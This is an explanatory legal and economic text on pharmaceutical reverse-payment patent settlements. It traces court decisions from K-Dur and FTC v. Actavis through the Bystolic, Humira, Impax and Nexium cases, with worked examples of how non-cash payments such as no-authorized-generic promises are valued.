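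Meanwhile, wholesalers and pharmacies had sued in New Jersey over the same payments. Their appeal led to the Third Circuit's *In re K-Dur Antitrust Litigation* (2012), in which Judge Sloviter rejected the scope-of-the-patent test. She wrote that the test assumed the brand would have won the patent case, the question the settlement had left open. Patent law presumes that a patent is valid, but only to decide who has to prove what at trial. Upsher and ESI had argued that their products fell outside Schering's patent, and the patent owner has the burden of proof on that issue.

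Sloviter ordered a quick look instead. If a brand pays a generic that agrees to delay, the payment is enough to establish an unreasonable restraint unless the companies show that it was for something other than the delay or that it helped competition. She thought payments that helped competition were probably rare, and gave the example of a modest payment that saves a generic company from bankruptcy so that it can start selling its drug.

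### The AndroGel suit

The FTC had lost its AndroGel case in the Eleventh Circuit three months before the K-Dur decision. The facts come mostly from the FTC's complaint, as the Supreme Court summarized it in *Federal Trade Commission v. Actavis, Inc.* (2013). The FDA approved AndroGel in 2000, and Solvay obtained the patent at issue in 2003, the year Actavis applied to sell its copy. Par did not file an application but agreed to share Paddock's legal costs in return for part of Paddock's profits.

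In 2006 Actavis agreed to wait until August 2015 to sell its generic version of AndroGel, and Paddock and Par made roughly similar promises. The patent was due to expire in early 2021. Solvay agreed to pay $12 million to Paddock, $60 million to Par and an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years to Actavis. The companies described the money as payment for services, such as Actavis's promotion of AndroGel to urologists. The FTC said that the services had little value and that Solvay was paying the generic makers not to compete.

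The FTC sued in January 2009. It first filed in California, with that state as co-plaintiff, according to NAAG, the national association of state attorneys general. A trial court in Georgia later dismissed the complaint, and the FTC appealed. The agency argued that Solvay would probably have lost the patent case, so the generics could have entered before 2015, according to a 2012 summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. FDA Law Blog's *Eleventh Circuit Rules Against the FTC in ANDROGEL Patent Settlement Appeal* reports that the court answered that a likely loss is not an actual loss, and compared litigation to Russian roulette. The court would not consider how strong a patent had been when the companies settled.

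### Why the patent did not protect the deal

The Supreme Court reversed 5–3 in June 2013, with Justice Alito not participating. Justice Breyer, writing for the majority, was willing to assume that a valid and infringed patent would have let Solvay charge enough to cover the payments, but he held that this did not make the settlement immune from antitrust challenge. The patent lawsuit was meant to determine whether Solvay had a right to exclude the generics, and the settlement ended it before that question was decided.

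Breyer therefore thought it wrong to judge the deal by patent policy alone. He relied on older cases in which the Court had found that patent settlements broke antitrust law. In United States v. Singer (1963), three sewing machine companies had settled their disputes by giving the broadest patent claims to the company best able to enforce them against others. In Breyer's reading, the Court had condemned that arrangement without first asking whether valid patents would have allowed it. He wrote that courts should start with an antitrust analysis and use it to decide whether a restraint goes beyond the patent.

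The companies' defenders had also argued that patent owners give up money in ordinary settlements. An owner that sues for $100 million and accepts $40 million has in a sense paid the other side $60 million. Breyer agreed that such settlements are normal and said he did not mean to cast doubt on them. But in those settlements, a company with a claim for damages accepts less than it asked for. Actavis had no such claim, and Solvay was paying it to stay out of the market.

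Breyer also found no support for immunity in the Hatch-Waxman Act, which encourages generic makers to challenge patents. He pointed out that both its sponsors had condemned these deals. Senator Hatch said in 2002 that the Act was not designed to let brand and generic companies agree to delay competition.

### Breyer's five reasons

Breyer accepted that settlements are valuable and understood the Eleventh Circuit's fear that every antitrust case would turn into a long, expensive trial of the patent. But he gave five reasons why the FTC should still have a chance to prove its case.

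Breyer's first reason was that the payment can seriously harm competition. In his example, a brand and a challenger divide $500 million in monopoly profit, most of which would have gone to buyers if the brand had lost in court. He noted that some brands pay a challenger more than it could have earned by winning and selling the drug. A group of 118 professors estimated that Solvay had done so.

He also had to explain why paying one challenger would not attract others. Part of his answer was that later challengers cannot earn the 180-day exclusivity. He added that if a company applies only after learning of the settlement, a suit by the brand will delay its approval for about 30 months. By paying the first challenger, the brand therefore removes the company that has the strongest motive and is closest to entering the market.

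Second, the harm will sometimes have no justification. Breyer accepted that a payment may be no more than roughly the legal costs the brand saves by settling, or a fair price for services such as distributing the drug. In those cases there is less reason to suspect that the brand is sharing its monopoly profit. But he reasoned that a court should not dismiss a complaint just because the payment might be justified, since the companies can offer their explanation in the antitrust case.

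Breyer's third reason was that a large payment is a strong sign that the brand has market power, which an important patent helps to provide.

Breyer's fourth reason addressed the fear that an antitrust court would have to retry the patent dispute. A court can usually infer the harm from the payment instead, much as the economists do. Breyer wrote that a large unexplained payment would normally mean the brand had serious doubts about its patent, and he called the payment's size a "workable surrogate for a patent's weakness."

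He recognized that the owner of a very valuable patent might pay a great deal to remove a small risk, but replied that preventing the risk of competition is itself the harm. This reply matters more than his remark about serious doubts, because a large payment is better evidence of delay than of a weak patent.

Finally, the companies can settle without a payment by agreeing to let the generic enter on a date before the patent expires. Buyers get some competition, and the brand keeps its exclusivity until that date. FTC figures that the Third Circuit cited in K-Dur show that nearly 75% of the Hatch-Waxman suits that settled in 2010 did so without a reverse payment. Breyer wrote that if two companies insist on a reverse payment, the question for antitrust law is why. If their main reason is to keep and share monopoly profit, the agreement is probably illegal unless they have some other justification.

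### Why the Court also refused the FTC's rule

The FTC had asked the Supreme Court to presume reverse payments unlawful and apply a quick look, much as Sloviter had done. Breyer declined because he did not think the harm was obvious enough. The same reasoning rules out Cardizem's per se approach for these settlements, since that approach would not even let the companies offer a justification.

According to Breyer, the likelihood of harm depends on the payment's size, both in itself and relative to the litigation costs the brand expected, whether it is independent of any services it might be paying for, and whether there is any other convincing justification. The effects may also differ between industries. In the AndroGel case, saved legal costs could explain only a small part of the money, so most of the dispute would have been about what the promotion to urologists was worth.

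Breyer did not want a full rule-of-reason trial on every point. The FTC would not have to prove the patent invalid or refute every possible defense, and trial judges could adjust the proof they required to the circumstances. He left the details to them and set no figure for a "large" payment. His opinion is unclear about which side must prove whether a payment was justified. He treated the lack of a justification as part of what makes a payment suspect, which suggests that the plaintiff must prove there was none, but he also wrote that defendants may show that one exists.

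### The dissent

Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Scalia and Thomas, would have kept the scope-of-the-patent test. He argued that a patent owner is safe from antitrust liability while acting within the scope of the patent, so the Court should ask whether the settlement gave Solvay more monopoly power than the patent already did. He said Solvay had "paid a competitor to respect its patent." Nobody alleged fraud or a sham lawsuit, and the generics could enter the market five years before the patent expired.

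Roberts read the older cases differently. The companies in Singer had worked together to shut out Japanese competitors, which no patent entitled them to do, and the Court had said they exceeded the limits of their patents. In other cases, patent owners had pooled their patents to fix prices or had restricted unpatented products. Roberts said that in the 123 years since the Sherman Act, the Court had never applied antitrust law to a patent settlement merely because the patent might be invalid. He has the better reading of Singer, but the precedents left the question open. Breyer could answer that Roberts had no Supreme Court decision allowing a patent owner to pay a challenger to give up, and no patent statute that clearly granted such a right.

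Roberts's main objection was that an antitrust court cannot avoid the question of the patent's validity. A company accused of an illegal settlement will want to argue that its patent was valid and allowed it to exclude the generic. The court must either try that defense or take away the protection the patent is meant to give. The generic manufacturer would also end up defending a patent it had recently attacked. In Roberts's view, a patent is valid or invalid whether or not a court has ruled, and the companies' uncertainty about its validity should not make them liable.

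Roberts imagined a brand that pays one challenger in 2005 because it is tired of litigation. A second challenger appears in 2006, the brand fights, and the Supreme Court unanimously upholds the patent. Under the majority's rule, the 2005 settlement could still be illegal. Breyer did not discuss this case, but his view that the harm lies in removing the risk of competition implies that Roberts was right about the result. The result is less absurd than Roberts suggests. Anderson had held in Valley Drug that courts should judge a settlement by what the companies knew when they signed it, so a brand would not be liable merely because its patent later fell. By the same principle, it seems that a brand should not escape liability merely because its patent was later upheld.

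Roberts also denied that a large payment shows doubt about the patent. A brand might be 95% sure of winning and still pay a lot to remove the remaining 5% risk. A court would need to see the advice the brand got from its lawyers to find out why it paid, and that advice is usually confidential. The majority again answered that paying to remove even a small risk can harm competition.

He then argued that the majority's logic had no limit. If it is wrong to remove the chance that a court will strike down a patent, then a settlement with an early entry date and no payment is also wrong, and so is an ordinary license to a company that might otherwise have sued. Breyer said only that such a settlement brings some competition, and that a payment may show the companies are sharing monopoly profit. In the economic models, settlements without a payment usually delay entry only a little, which answers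 the objection more fully.

Roberts cited evidence about later challengers that Breyer did not address. Companies that file on the same first day share the 180 days, and in 2005 an average of 11 generic makers did so for each drug. Roberts thought that a brand that paid off one of them would attract the rest, and that later challengers would have about as much reason to sue as challengers in any other industry. Breyer relied on a treatise that called such payments "virtually unheard of" outside pharmaceuticals when only one side owns a patent. Roberts replied that settlements elsewhere are private, so nobody would know whether they include such payments. The AndroGel deal suggests that a brand can afford to pay several challengers if the drug is profitable enough.

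Roberts predicted that the ruling would lead to fewer settlements, because companies settle more easily when they have more to trade. Breyer answered that they could still bargain over the entry date. Roberts also expected fewer patent challenges. According to a study of the previous decade's cases, generics had won 82 and lost 89, and a company facing those odds might not challenge a patent without the hope of a cash settlement. The majority did not respond to this argument. Roberts also wished the trial courts "good luck" in applying the rule of reason, and he noted that Congress had considered 11 bills on the subject since 2006 and passed none.

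### How the AndroGel case ended

The case went back to Georgia, where the court scheduled a trial for March 4, 2019, but the FTC settled with the main companies shortly before then. Teva, which by then owned Actavis, accepted a ten-year order that resolved this suit and two others, according to the FTC (2019). Unlike an earlier order against Teva, the new order did not allow no-AG promises, in which a brand agrees not to sell an authorized generic for a time.

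AbbVie, which by then owned Solvay's business, also agreed to a ten-year order. The FTC said the order would bar AbbVie from certain settlements that delay a generic and include either a no-AG promise or a business deal, signed at the same time, that pays the generic company. AbbVie could still agree on a later entry date and pay up to $7 million for saved litigation costs. Because both companies settled, the FTC's case against them ended without a verdict on whether Solvay had paid Actavis for promotion or for delay.

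## What counts as a payment

Disputes like the one over Actavis's promotion work have continued because plain cash payments, like Hoechst's to Andrx, have become rare. The FTC's *Brief of Amicus Curiae Federal Trade Commission* (2023), filed in support of buyers of the blood-pressure drug Bystolic, explains that companies began to disguise such payments after the agency and private plaintiffs challenged them. Around the time of the settlement, the brand would sign a second contract with the generic and overpay it for ingredients, development work or patents. Lawyers call this second contract a side deal. This account is slightly too simple, because Schering was already describing its $60 million payment to Upsher-Smith as license fees in 1997.

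The payment is still what the brand-name drugmaker gives up minus what it gets back other than the delay, but both can be hard to measure in these deals.

### What a no-AG promise is worth

If the brand promises not to sell an authorized generic, the first filer usually has the whole generic market to itself for its 180 days.

A 2011 FTC study, cited in the Third Circuit's *King Drug Company of Florence, Inc. v. SmithKline Beecham Corporation* (2015), found that competition from an authorized generic cuts the first filer's revenue by 40% to 52% on average. The first filer loses sales and has to charge less. Generic wholesale prices average 70% of the brand's earlier price when there is an authorized generic, and 80% when there isn't.

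Suppose a drug sells for $1 billion a year at the brand's price, or about $500 million over the 180 days, and generics take 80% of the prescriptions. If the brand sells an authorized generic, the first filer makes 60% of the generic sales and the brand makes the other 40%.

| Over the 180 days | No authorized generic | With an authorized generic |
|---|---|---|
| Generic price, as a share of the brand's earlier price | 80% | 70% |
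| First filer's revenue | $320 million | $168 million |
| Brand's revenue from the authorized generic | 0 | $112 million |
| Buyers' total spending on generics | $320 million | $280 million |

The promise is worth $152 million in revenue to the first filer, while the brand gives up only $112 million. Buyers supply the other $40 million by paying the higher price. A full calculation would also subtract manufacturing costs. The promise therefore costs the brand less than giving the challenger the same value in cash.

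The earlier formula for delay should use the brand's loss. If generic entry would cost this brand $600 million a year and settling saves it $10 million in legal costs, the brand must be getting at least two months of delay for its $112 million. The generic may be willing to wait much longer.

A brand's promise not to sell an authorized generic is a payment only if the brand would otherwise have sold one. A brand that never meant to sell one gives up nothing, so Edlin and colleagues stressed that the generic's benefit must come from something costly to the brand. The Third Circuit thought that launching an authorized generic would normally make economic sense for a brand, so a promise not to launch one needs explaining.

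### King Drug and Loestrin

King Drug concerned Lamictal, GlaxoSmithKline's (GSK's) treatment for epilepsy and bipolar disorder. Teva was the first filer. After a trial in January 2005, the judge ruled that the main claim of GSK's patent was invalid. The companies settled in February, before the judge ruled on the other claims.

GSK let Teva sell chewable tablets from June 2005, about three years before the patent expired. That market was worth only about $50 million a year, compared with about $2 billion for ordinary tablets. Teva agreed not to sell ordinary tablets until July 2008, or until March 2008 if GSK did not obtain six months of extra protection for testing the drug in children. GSK promised not to sell an authorized generic until January 2009.

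A group of states supporting the buyers put generic sales of Lamictal in 2008 at $671 million. If nearly all of that went to Teva because it faced no authorized generic, the promise was worth very roughly $270 million to $350 million to Teva, based on the FTC's percentages. The FTC also estimated the value at hundreds of millions of dollars by comparing Lamictal with Paxil, a drug with similar sales.

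The trial court dismissed the buyers' suit both before and after Actavis because it read "payment" to mean money. The Third Circuit reversed. It reasoned that a brand can use a no-AG promise, just as it can use cash, to persuade a generic company to drop its challenge. The court added that buyers may then be harmed both by a longer wait for the first generic and by the lack of a competing generic when it arrives.

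GSK and Teva argued that the promise was an exclusive license, which patent law expressly allows. The court replied that the right to grant licenses does not include a right to use them to buy off a challenger. In Palmer, the bar-exam case, the Supreme Court had condemned an agreement that also involved an exclusive license.

They also argued that Teva had gained only an early entry date, which Actavis permits. But an early date could not have made Teva the only generic seller for six months unless GSK also held back its own generic. Teva had brought another lawsuit when GSK offered pharmacies Lamictal at a generic price just before Teva's launch. In that suit, Teva described the no-AG promise as part of what had induced it to give up its patent defenses.

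The ruling let the buyers pursue their case, without deciding whether the deal was illegal. The Supreme Court declined to review it in 2016.

The First Circuit's *In re Loestrin 24 Fe Antitrust Litigation* (2016) dealt with a longer list of favors. Warner Chilcott sold the oral contraceptive Loestrin 24, and the first generic challenger was Watson, later called Actavis. In 2009 Watson agreed to wait five years to launch its generic, until six months before the patent expired. In return, Warner promised not to sell an authorized generic for Watson's first 180 days, and not to license any other generic maker during that time. Watson had forfeited its legal exclusivity by missing an FDA deadline, so these promises restored much of what it had lost. Warner also agreed to pay Watson to help promote a hormone therapy, and gave it the exclusive right to earn brand sales of a new contraceptive.

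A second challenger, Lupin, settled in 2010 and agreed not to sell its generic until the month the patent expired. It received a license to sell an authorized generic of another Warner contraceptive, a conditional right to sell a Warner-supplied generic of a bowel drug, and money toward its legal fees.

The trial judge dismissed the suits because he thought Actavis covered only cash. He wrote that non-cash terms were "almost impossible to measure" by the Supreme Court's standards, but he admitted serious doubts about the result, since companies would respond by no longer using cash. The First Circuit reversed, warning that a cash-only rule would give drug companies "carte blanche." It pointed out that Solvay's payments in Actavis had themselves been part of side deals for promotion, and that judges in antitrust cases already have to assess complicated business practices.

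The court also considered how exact a complaint must be. Plaintiffs must supply enough information to estimate whether a payment is large and unjustified, but they do not need precise figures, because defendants often hold the evidence of fair value. The court did not decide whether Warner's promises met that standard.

### Forgiven debts, favorable supply and royalties

A brand can also pay a generic by giving up a legal claim against it. In a 2017 case over the cholesterol drug Lipitor, buyers alleged that the brand had done this by settling a separate damages suit over a different drug. The generic paid $1 million to settle that suit, and the buyers said its potential liability was much higher. The Third Circuit allowed the buyers' case to proceed. To value a dropped claim, a court would estimate what the brand could have expected to recover and subtract what it accepted. For example,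 a 60% chance of winning $100 million is worth $60 million, so a brand that drops the claim for $1 million has transferred $59 million.

The Lipitor release differs from the ordinary compromise over damages that Breyer accepted in Actavis, where the result falls between what the patent owner would get by winning the suit and what it would get by losing. In *Back to 2012*, Carrier draws a general test from this difference: anything the generic could not have obtained by winning the patent case is suspect. The release fails that test. So does a no-AG promise, because a generic that defeats the patent still has to compete with the brand's authorized generic.

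In another case, decided by the Third Circuit in 2020, the FTC alleged that a brand-name company had agreed to supply the generic company with a different drug at a favorable price. That favor is worth the discount from a normal price, multiplied by the quantity. The trial court had thought the deal might be justified because the generic company was paying for the drug. The appeals court said this might be a good defense, but judging it would require evidence and expert analysis.

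Royalties raise a similar difficulty because the money appears to flow in the normal direction, from the generic to the brand. Suppose the first filer in the example pays the brand a royalty of 40% of its sales, which drops to zero if the brand launches an authorized generic. If the brand doesn't launch one, it collects $128 million in royalties and the first filer keeps $192 million. If it does, it earns $112 million and the first filer keeps $168 million. The brand hasn't promised not to launch, but both companies earn more if it doesn't, and buyers again pay $40 million more.

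Whether this royalty clause contains a payment depends on what the companies would have agreed on instead. If they would have agreed on a flat 40% royalty, the brand could have launched and earned about $179 million, so it has given up $51 million. If they would have agreed on no royalty, the brand has given up nothing, although the clause still suppresses competition. Carrier reports that one court recognized that royalty payments may be "effectively a kickback".

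Acceleration clauses, which let a generic enter early if another generic does, are even harder to classify. Some of the Loestrin plaintiffs called Watson's clause a payment intended to discourage other challengers. A New York trial court held in 2015 that similar clauses were not plausibly anticompetitive, because they bring in more sellers once one generic has entered. The clauses have both effects, and which is larger depends on whether another generic was likely to enter early.

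### Bystolic and the fair value of a side deal

Forest Laboratories sold Bystolic under a patent that expired in December 2021. Seven generic makers shared first-filer status, and Forest sued them all. In 2012 and 2013, each agreed to wait until September 2021 to sell its generic, three months before the patent expired. Forest made payments for legal costs, which were either fixed or capped at amounts between $200,000 and $2 million. At about the same time, it signed business deals with the generic makers. By the buyers' figures, five of these deals would have cost Forest about $115 million if every milestone payment had come due.

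The buyers alleged that the deals were disguised payments for delay, and noted that Forest's lawyers had called them "side deals" in emails. A trial judge dismissed the case twice, and the Second Circuit affirmed in *In re Bystolic Antitrust Litigation* (2024). Judge Jacobs wrote that plaintiffs must allege facts making it plausible that a payment was both large and unjustified. He reviewed each deal and decided the case solely on whether the payments were plausibly unjustified.

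The largest deal was with Hetero, which was to receive at least $37.5 million for supplying Bystolic's active ingredient. The buyers argued that Forest did not need a second supplier, because Janssen had agreed seven months earlier to supply all it required through 2021. Jacobs answered that a company might reasonably want one for a billion-dollar drug. Forest had warned investors about relying on single sources, and both supply contracts had terms that helped it seek lower prices elsewhere.

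Torrent sold Forest ten patents, none yet issued in the United States, for up to $17 million. The drug buyers thought this odd because Forest had just spent $357 million on Bystolic's patents. Jacobs thought the new purchase was modest by comparison, and Forest was developing a related drug. Glenmark received $15 million for joint research on a new type of drug and the first right to negotiate a license. The drug buyers said the license right was worth less than $6 million, but the contract assigned most of the money to research.

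The plaintiffs alleged that in the last arrangement Forest passed at least $15 million to Watson through a third company, Moksha8. They conceded that they could not tell precisely how, and Jacobs wrote that the court could not tell either.

The opinion suggests that the buyers could have strengthened their complaint by comparing the price with what other suppliers charged for the same ingredient or service. If they relied on an earlier contract for comparison, as they did with Glenmark, they needed to explain why the two were alike. They also needed facts showing that Forest had no use for what it bought. The lack of any public document mentioning a need was not enough, because companies seldom announce such plans. Plaintiffs do not have to rule out every innocent explanation, but the court will read the contracts itself and can dismiss the case if it finds an obvious business reason in them.

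The law firm O'Melveny reads the decision as depending on the failure to show that the deals were shams, not on the size of the payments or even whether they exceeded the value of the services. That reading may go too far, since Jacobs also faulted the buyers for not putting the payments in context. It would also make a poor rule, because if a brand pays $30 million for real services worth $10 million, the deal is not a sham, but $20 million of it is still a payment. The First Circuit had treated the excess in an overpriced service contract as a payment.

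The FTC had urged the court to require less of plaintiffs. It argued that they need only point to peculiar circumstances, such as a rushed negotiation, no earlier interest in the product or a departure from industry practice, a standard it had applied in its case against Impax. The defendants would then have to explain the deals, since they have the evidence. According to the complaint, Forest had sought no competing bids and had signed at least five lucrative deals with challengers who all agreed to the same entry date.

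The FTC is probably right that the pattern is more suspicious than any single deal. One settling challenger might happen to be a good supplier, but finding useful business with nearly every company it was suing would be a larger coincidence for Forest. Jacobs said he had considered the deals together as well as separately, but nearly all his analysis is about individual contracts. On the other hand, the FTC had investigated these settlements and decided not to sue.

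### Humira and entry dates on two continents

AbbVie's Humira, a treatment for arthritis and other immune disorders, was the best-selling drug in the United States. It is a biologic, a drug made from living organisms, and companies that wanted to sell close copies, called biosimilars, faced a large collection of AbbVie patents. They settled with AbbVie on terms that let them enter the European market before the American one. American buyers alleged that AbbVie had paid for the American delay with early access to Europe. The trial court acknowledged that the terms gave the biosimilar makers hundreds of millions of dollars in European revenue, and gave AbbVie extra time without biosimilar competition in the United States, worth billions.

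The Seventh Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case in 2022. Wilson Sonsini's *Seventh Circuit Affirms Denial of Claims Brought Against AbbVie* explains that the judges saw the settlements as separate agreements under different patent systems. In each, AbbVie let competitors enter the market before its last patents expired and paid no money. Judge Easterbrook agreed with the trial judge's summary, "0 + 0 = 0," meaning that the settlements did not amount to a payment when taken together.

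Carrier objects that the sum leaves out what the companies could trade between the two settlements. No American court could have awarded the biosimilar makers an earlier start in Europe, so under his test the European date looks like a payment. He also notes that the Third Circuit has warned against letting companies escape liability by splitting one bargain into two contracts.

The objection is sound in principle. Suppose the companies would have chosen entry in year 5 in both markets if they had bargained over each separately. If they agree on year 3 in Europe and year 7 in America, AbbVie has given up two years of exclusivity in Europe as payment for two more in America. Easterbrook's sum is correct only if each date is the one the companies would have agreed on had they negotiated over that market alone.

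But the dates alone don't show which of these happened. AbbVie's European patents may have been weaker. To find out, an American court would have to judge the strength of foreign patents, which would add to the patent litigation Breyer hoped to avoid. A court can compare a cash payment with the legal bill, but it has no such benchmark for an early date in Europe. Internal documents might show that the negotiators traded one date for the other. Because the court dismissed the case on the complaint, the buyers never got to look for them in discovery.

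### The boundary and the case for disguise

Under these rulings, a brand can still pay a challenger roughly what the brand saves in legal costs by settling, plus a fair price for real goods or services, and an earlier entry date alone does not count as a payment. Anything else of value may count as a payment, even if it is not cash.

Critics say this boundary makes payments easy to disguise. A brand-name drugmaker that wants to pay $20 million for delay can add it to the price of a contract for something plausible, and outsiders will struggle to prove the markup before discovery. The markup is harder to prove in more complicated deals, as the Bystolic plaintiffs found with Moksha8. The appeals courts also differ in how much a complaint must allege. The Third Circuit has said plaintiffs need only allege the lack of a convincing justification, so the Bystolic complaint might well have survived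 there.

Jacobs answered that a looser test would deter ordinary settlements. He relied on Judge Posner, who warned in 2003 that every defendant who settles gets something for it, and that if any such benefit counts as a forbidden payment, "we shall have no more patent settlements." Jacobs also shared Roberts's fear that generic makers would bring fewer challenges. A weak complaint that survives can also force companies into years of expensive discovery.

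Posner's warning is persuasive for terms that belong to the patent dispute itself, such as the entry date, but much less so for a separate contract to buy ingredients or fund research. The FTC reports that only two of 458 drug patent settlements in fiscal years 2016 and 2017 included a side deal. Those two disputes may have been unusually hard to settle, but the other 456 were settled without one. A brand-name company that really needs a second supplier can also ask for competing bids and keep the records.

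## Proving delay, justification and damages at trial

Showing that a brand gave a challenger something valuable is only the first part of a trial under the rule of reason. The FTC's case against Impax Laboratories over the painkiller Opana ER illustrates the remaining parts well because Impax never denied receiving a large payment.

### Opana ER under the rule of reason

Endo began selling Opana ER, a slow-release form of the opioid oxymorphone, in 2006. In January 2008 it sued Impax, the first filer, which blocked FDA approval of Impax's generic until June 2010. In early talks Impax proposed four entry dates between January 2011 and January 2012, and Endo rejected them all. The FDA tentatively approved the generic in May 2010. Endo reopened negotiations three days later, and the companies settled in June, just after the patent trial began.

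Endo expected a generic to cut Opana ER's sales by 85% within three months. It also planned a "product hop," in which it would withdraw the original drug and move patients to a crush-resistant version with new patents. Pharmacists automatically substitute a generic only if it is equivalent to the prescribed drug, and Impax's copy would not be equivalent to the new version. Endo needed six to nine months to switch patients. It projected 2016 sales of about $200 million for the new version if they switched before the generic arrived, and $10 million if the generic came first.

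Impax agreed to wait until January 1, 2013 to enter the market. In return, Endo promised not to sell an authorized generic until that July. Endo also promised Impax a credit if sales of the original drug fell by more than half before Impax entered, which insured Impax against the product hop. Impax also received a license to Endo's current and future patents on the drug, plus $10 million, and possibly $30 million more, for joint work on a Parkinson's treatment.

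The FTC charged both companies, and Endo settled. An administrative law judge at the agency heard 37 witnesses and cleared Impax, finding that the deal's benefits outweighed its harm. The commissioners unanimously reversed that decision. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the commissioners in *Impax Laboratories v. Federal Trade Commission*, an opinion by Judge Costa (2021).

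Impax did not contest market power, so Costa dealt with it in a footnote. He then counted two parts of the payment: the $24.5 million that Endo's promise not to sell an authorized generic had added to Impax's projected profits, and the $102 million in credits that Endo eventually paid. The FTC estimated that settling saved Endo only $3 million in legal costs. Even if the $10 million for Parkinson's research bought real services, more than $100 million remained unexplained.

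The $102 million is the least certain of these figures, because Endo would have owed less if sales had held up. Costa thought the amount was probably close to what the companies expected when they signed. That seems reasonable, since Endo was already planning the product hop that would make the credit due.

Impax argued that the FTC also had to estimate Endo's chance of winning the patent case, because if Endo was very likely to win, a license to enter before the patents expired would have been good for buyers. Costa answered that Actavis had rejected this argument. He added that a challenger expecting to lose would have been happy to enter a few months before expiry without any payment. Competition from Impax was also a real possibility, since the FDA gave final approval within a week of the settlement and Impax had taken steps to launch.

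Impax then had to show that the settlement had benefits. It pointed out that it could enter the market nine months before Endo's patents expired and that its license protected it from any patents Endo obtained later. The commissioners had refused to count these benefits because they came from the license, not the payment. Costa assumed, without deciding, that the benefits counted, and asked whether the companies could have achieved them with less harm to competition.

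### The settlement the companies could have made

The commissioners had found that Endo and Impax could have settled with an earlier entry date and no payment. Costa identified three kinds of evidence for this.

Industry practice was one kind of evidence. Only 30% of the patent settlements that companies filed with the FTC from 2004 to 2009 both compensated the generic company and limited its entry. In the year after Actavis, more than 80% of brand-generic settlements had no reverse payment.

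The commissioners also disbelieved Impax's chief negotiator, who testified that Endo had been "adamant" about preventing entry before 2013. He had earlier said he could not remember whether Impax had asked for a date before January 2013. Impax had proposed entry dates up to January 2012, but there was no sign that it had sought an entry date later in 2012.

The last kind of evidence was economic. If Endo was willing to pay more than $100 million for an entry date of January 2013, it would presumably have accepted an earlier date to keep the money. Impax would have preferred the payment, but Costa held that a company's wish to share in monopoly profits does not make an alternative impractical.

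The evidence was probably closer than this suggests. Endo launched its new version in March 2012, and the six to nine months it needed to switch patients would have ended between September and December. January 2013 was therefore about the earliest date that suited its plan, and the negotiator may have been right that Endo would not move. But Impax could hardly have relied on this, because it would have been defending the date as the one Endo needed to avoid generic competition. Costa also noted that a settlement with the same date and no payment would have been better for buyers, since Endo could have sold an authorized generic during Impax's first six months. He had to decide only whether a reasonable person could agree with the commissioners, not what Endo would have done.

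### Why hindsight did not rescue the deal

By 2021 the settlement looked much better for patients than it had in 2010. Endo had obtained more patents and won court orders in 2015 and 2016 that kept every generic copy of the new version off the market. In 2017 it withdrew that version after the FDA raised safety concerns. Impax had kept selling its copy of the original drug, and that copy was now the only extended-release oxymorphone patients could buy.

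Costa refused to consider any of this. He applied the rule from Valley Drug that courts judge an agreement as of the day the companies sign it, which had helped the defendants there but worked against Impax. Endo and Impax could not have known in 2010 how the later patent cases would end or that the new drug would fail. If later events counted, one of two identical agreements could be illegal only because of what happened after it was signed.

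Even with hindsight, the argument justifies the license more than the payment, because the companies could have agreed to a license covering future patents without the $100 million.

The FTC ordered Impax not to make similar deals in future, but it imposed no fine and left the agreement with Endo in place.

### What private buyers must prove

Buyers who want damages have to prove more than the FTC does. The First Circuit explained in *In re Nexium (Esomeprazole) Antitrust Litigation* (2016) that Congress lets the FTC enforce the antitrust laws directly, while private plaintiffs must also show that the violation injured them. In a reverse-payment case, buyers must prove that a generic would have entered earlier without the payment, and then how much they overpaid. The law firm Katten notes that the FTC might have to meet similar requirements if it sought money, but the Supreme Court has sharply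 limited its power to seek it.

This makes later events relevant again. A court can find in 2021 that an agreement was illegal when the companies signed it, whatever happened next. But it cannot award damages for a generic that would never have reached the market even without the agreement, including when the reason was something nobody foresaw.

Buyers who lost a chance of earlier competition may still be unable to prove a loss. Suppose a patent has ten years left, the brand has a 60% chance of winning in court, and it pays the generic to stay out for all ten years. Litigation would have given buyers four years of competition on average. But a civil plaintiff usually has to show that its account is more likely than not, and this generic would probably have lost. Buyers who argue only that it would have won will recover nothing. They have a much better case if they can show that the companies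 would have settled without a payment. With the profits from the earlier example and no legal costs, that settlement would have let the generic enter after six years, and the buyers could claim for all four remaining years.

Buyers have tried three ways of proving that a generic would have entered the market earlier. One is to argue that the generic would have won the patent case. Buyers must then litigate the patent within the antitrust case, which Breyer had hoped to avoid, and show that a final ruling would have come soon enough to allow earlier entry.

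The buyers can also argue that the generic would have launched at risk, meaning before the patent case ended. The First Circuit requires some evidence that the patent was invalid or not infringed, since selling a drug that infringes a valid patent is unlawful. The buyers therefore still have to argue about the patent, even though generic companies sometimes launch at risk when they are unsure of winning.

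The third way is to argue that the companies would have agreed to an earlier date for generic entry. The buyers then don't need a ruling on the patent, but they must reconstruct a negotiation that never took place, and the people who know most about what the companies would have accepted work for the defendants. Whichever way they choose, the buyers must also show that the generic would have had FDA approval in time.

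Soter (2018), in *Causation in Reverse Payment Antitrust Claims*, calls the approach of the First and Third Circuits narrow and contrasts it with that of California's Supreme Court and several federal courts. The narrow approach makes buyers prove details of the abandoned patent case that the Supreme Court thought usually unnecessary when the government sues. Costa also cited Soter's warning that companies might escape liability by insisting that they would never have made a lawful deal. The narrow approach does create that risk, but damages are meant to repay a loss, and it is hard to see how a court could calculate that loss without deciding roughly when the generic would have arrived.

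### Nexium: a violation without damages

Nexium, AstraZeneca's heartburn drug, had American sales of at least $3 billion a year. In April 2008 Ranbaxy, the first filer, agreed not to launch its generic until May 27, 2014, when two of the patents expired. AstraZeneca promised not to sell an authorized generic during Ranbaxy's 180 days of exclusivity. It also hired Ranbaxy to make some of its Nexium and to distribute authorized generics of two other drugs.

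In February 2009 the FDA stopped reviewing applications that relied on data from the Indian factory where Ranbaxy planned to make its generic. Ranbaxy never got approval, and it lost its exclusivity. Teva launched the first generic in February 2015.

The buyers therefore could not simply say that Ranbaxy would have launched sooner. They argued that without the payment AstraZeneca would have given Ranbaxy an earlier date, and that Teva would then have obtained the same date or launched in partnership with Ranbaxy. The buyers told the judge they would not try to prove that Teva would have won its patent case. He later ruled that they had offered no adequate evidence that any of the patents would have been found invalid.

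The trial in Boston lasted six weeks in late 2014 and was the first pay-for-delay jury trial since Actavis. The jurors found that AstraZeneca had market power, that it had made a large and unjustified payment to Ranbaxy, and that the settlement was unreasonably anticompetitive. But they did not find that AstraZeneca would otherwise have agreed to let Ranbaxy launch before May 27, 2014, so the buyers recovered no damages. The First Circuit upheld the verdict in 2016.

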